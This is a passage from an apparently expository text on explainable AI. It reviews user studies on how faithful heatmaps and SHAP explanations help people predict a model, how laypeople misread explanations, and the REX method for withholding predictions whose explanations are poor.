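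Researchers generated curves of 200 time points by adding one feature, 30 points wide, at a random position on a random line. The feature was a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily pick out the added one. A heatmap highlighted part of the curve as the reason for the AI's decision. The "AI" was the rule that had generated the curves, so the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly.

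The experiment had three steps:

1. Assign each of 200 people at random to one level of correctness. The highlighted area overlapped with the true feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. At 70%, it was nine time points too far to one side.
2. Show each person 20 practice curves. The person predicts the AI's decision for each one and then sees the answer.
3. Show 20 more curves without the answers, and count how many decisions the person predicts correctly.

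Afterwards, the participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Decisions predicted correctly | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

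Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors matter little. A steady decline would fit the data about as well. The average fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points in the first two steps down, and by then it was so close to the level expected from guessing that it had little room to fall further.

On either reading, a better faithfulness score may not help anyone. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference to these participants, although a gain of that size would look large in a table of results. The effect of raising it from 85% to 100% was uncertain, and the experiment tested no step smaller than 15 points. A developer who gains two or three points on a faithfulness metric therefore cannot use this experiment to claim that users will understand the model better. The overlap in this experiment also cannot be converted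 into a comprehensiveness or infidelity score, so the results do not identify a score that is good enough.

The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 decisions, while many of the others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all. Only 12 of the 23 who did well with correct heatmaps could name the pattern, though it may be hard to put into words.

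People were poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although the group performed barely better than chance. People's ratings of their understanding were somewhat related to their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but almost unrelated at lower levels of correctness.

Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. The task was also artificial, with one simple rule and an AI that never made a mistake. In practice, a correct explanation may describe a model that uses the wrong evidence, and people might react to that differently.

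### Reading too much into an explanation

A faithful explanation can mislead people who draw conclusions it does not support. In the loan model, for example, an applicant who sees the Shapley value of 0.25 for missed payments might expect that clearing them would lower the score, but the score would not change.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied this kind of mistake in *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026). They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all of the interviewers' questions.

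The participants rarely noticed when an explanation lacked the answer. Four of the nine used the sign and size of an attribution to predict what would happen if the feature increased, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unsafe. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve.

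Showing the three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some participants took a second explanation as confirmation of what they had wrongly inferred from the first. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying a suitable explanation also left many of the mistakes uncorrected, because it never told people why the first explanation could not be used to answer their questions.

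Xuan and colleagues then ran an online study with 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation didn't contain the answer and why. A third group had a chatbot that did this and then supplied an explanation that did contain the answer.

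The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. For six of these, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this:

| Help received beforehand | Attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits and supplied another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

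With the attributions, accuracy also rose on the questions that people could answer, from 67.6% with only the note to 80.4% with the fuller chatbot. People therefore seem to have learned what the explanation meant, and not just to choose "cannot tell" more often. However, they had also spent six or seven minutes asking questions and took the test straight afterwards, so some of the improvement may reflect extra practice and may not last.

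Faithfulness metrics cannot detect this problem because they test the explanation, not the reader. Even with the most help, people gave definite answers to more than a third of the questions that had no definite answer. The results suggest that lenders should state in refusal notices what a listed reason does not imply. For example, a notice could say that fixing the listed problem would not necessarily reverse the decision.

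### Withholding poorly explained predictions

A system could also avoid showing people its worst explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues propose that a model should withhold both its prediction and its explanation when the explanation is poor, and pass the case to a person. Their checker, REX, works as follows:

1. Compute the SHAP attributions for the prediction, and measure their faithfulness and their stability over repeated runs.
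2. Feed the attributions and the two measurements to a classifier, which gives the explanation a quality score. The classifier has learned from explanations labelled good or bad.
3. Withhold the prediction if the score is below a chosen threshold.

In the main tests, an explanation counted as good if it was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, and a simulated person found it plausible. Stradiotti and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that REX scores a randomly chosen good explanation higher than a randomly chosen bad one. It was 0.67 on breast cancer treatment, 0.77 on sleep monitoring, 0.90 on photographs of celebrities, 0.94 on census incomes and 0.99 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

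REX has a built-in advantage because it receives the faithfulness and stability measurements that determine two of the three criteria. It also receives the attributions used to judge the third, plausibility. The simulated person compares these attributions with a fixed list of features that should or should not matter. On COMPAS, the list contains only sex and race, and an explanation is plausible only if both have an attribution of zero. When a language model judged plausibility instead, the AUROC on COMPAS fell from 0.99 to 0.70, and scores across the five datasets ranged from 0.70 to 0.87.

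The COMPAS rule also gives a bad label to any explanation that faithfully reports a model's use of race.

Stradiotti and colleagues also tested REX on human ratings. They trained a model that uses five features, such as the distance to the goal, to estimate the chance that a football shot scores. Then 175 people who watch and play football rated explanations of the estimates for 1,050 shots. Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the way they would explain the estimate themselves. Explanations with an average rating below 3 counted as low quality.

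The researchers excluded careless raters and any explanation whose ratings varied widely, which left 718 explanations. REX had an AUROC of 0.64 on these, compared with 0.46 for the model's confidence and 0.53 for the best of the other methods. At 0.64, REX would still rank a bad explanation above a good one about 36% of the time. It would probably do worse in ordinary use, where nobody removes the explanations that people disagree about. The ratings measure plausibility, so this test does not show whether REX can detect unfaithful explanations.

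Withholding more predictions removes more bad explanations but leaves more work for people. On the sleep data, 60% of the explanations counted as low-quality. The tests withheld at most 25% of predictions, and at that rate even a perfect checker would leave 47% of the remaining predictions with bad explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions when a system withholds its poorly explained predictions.
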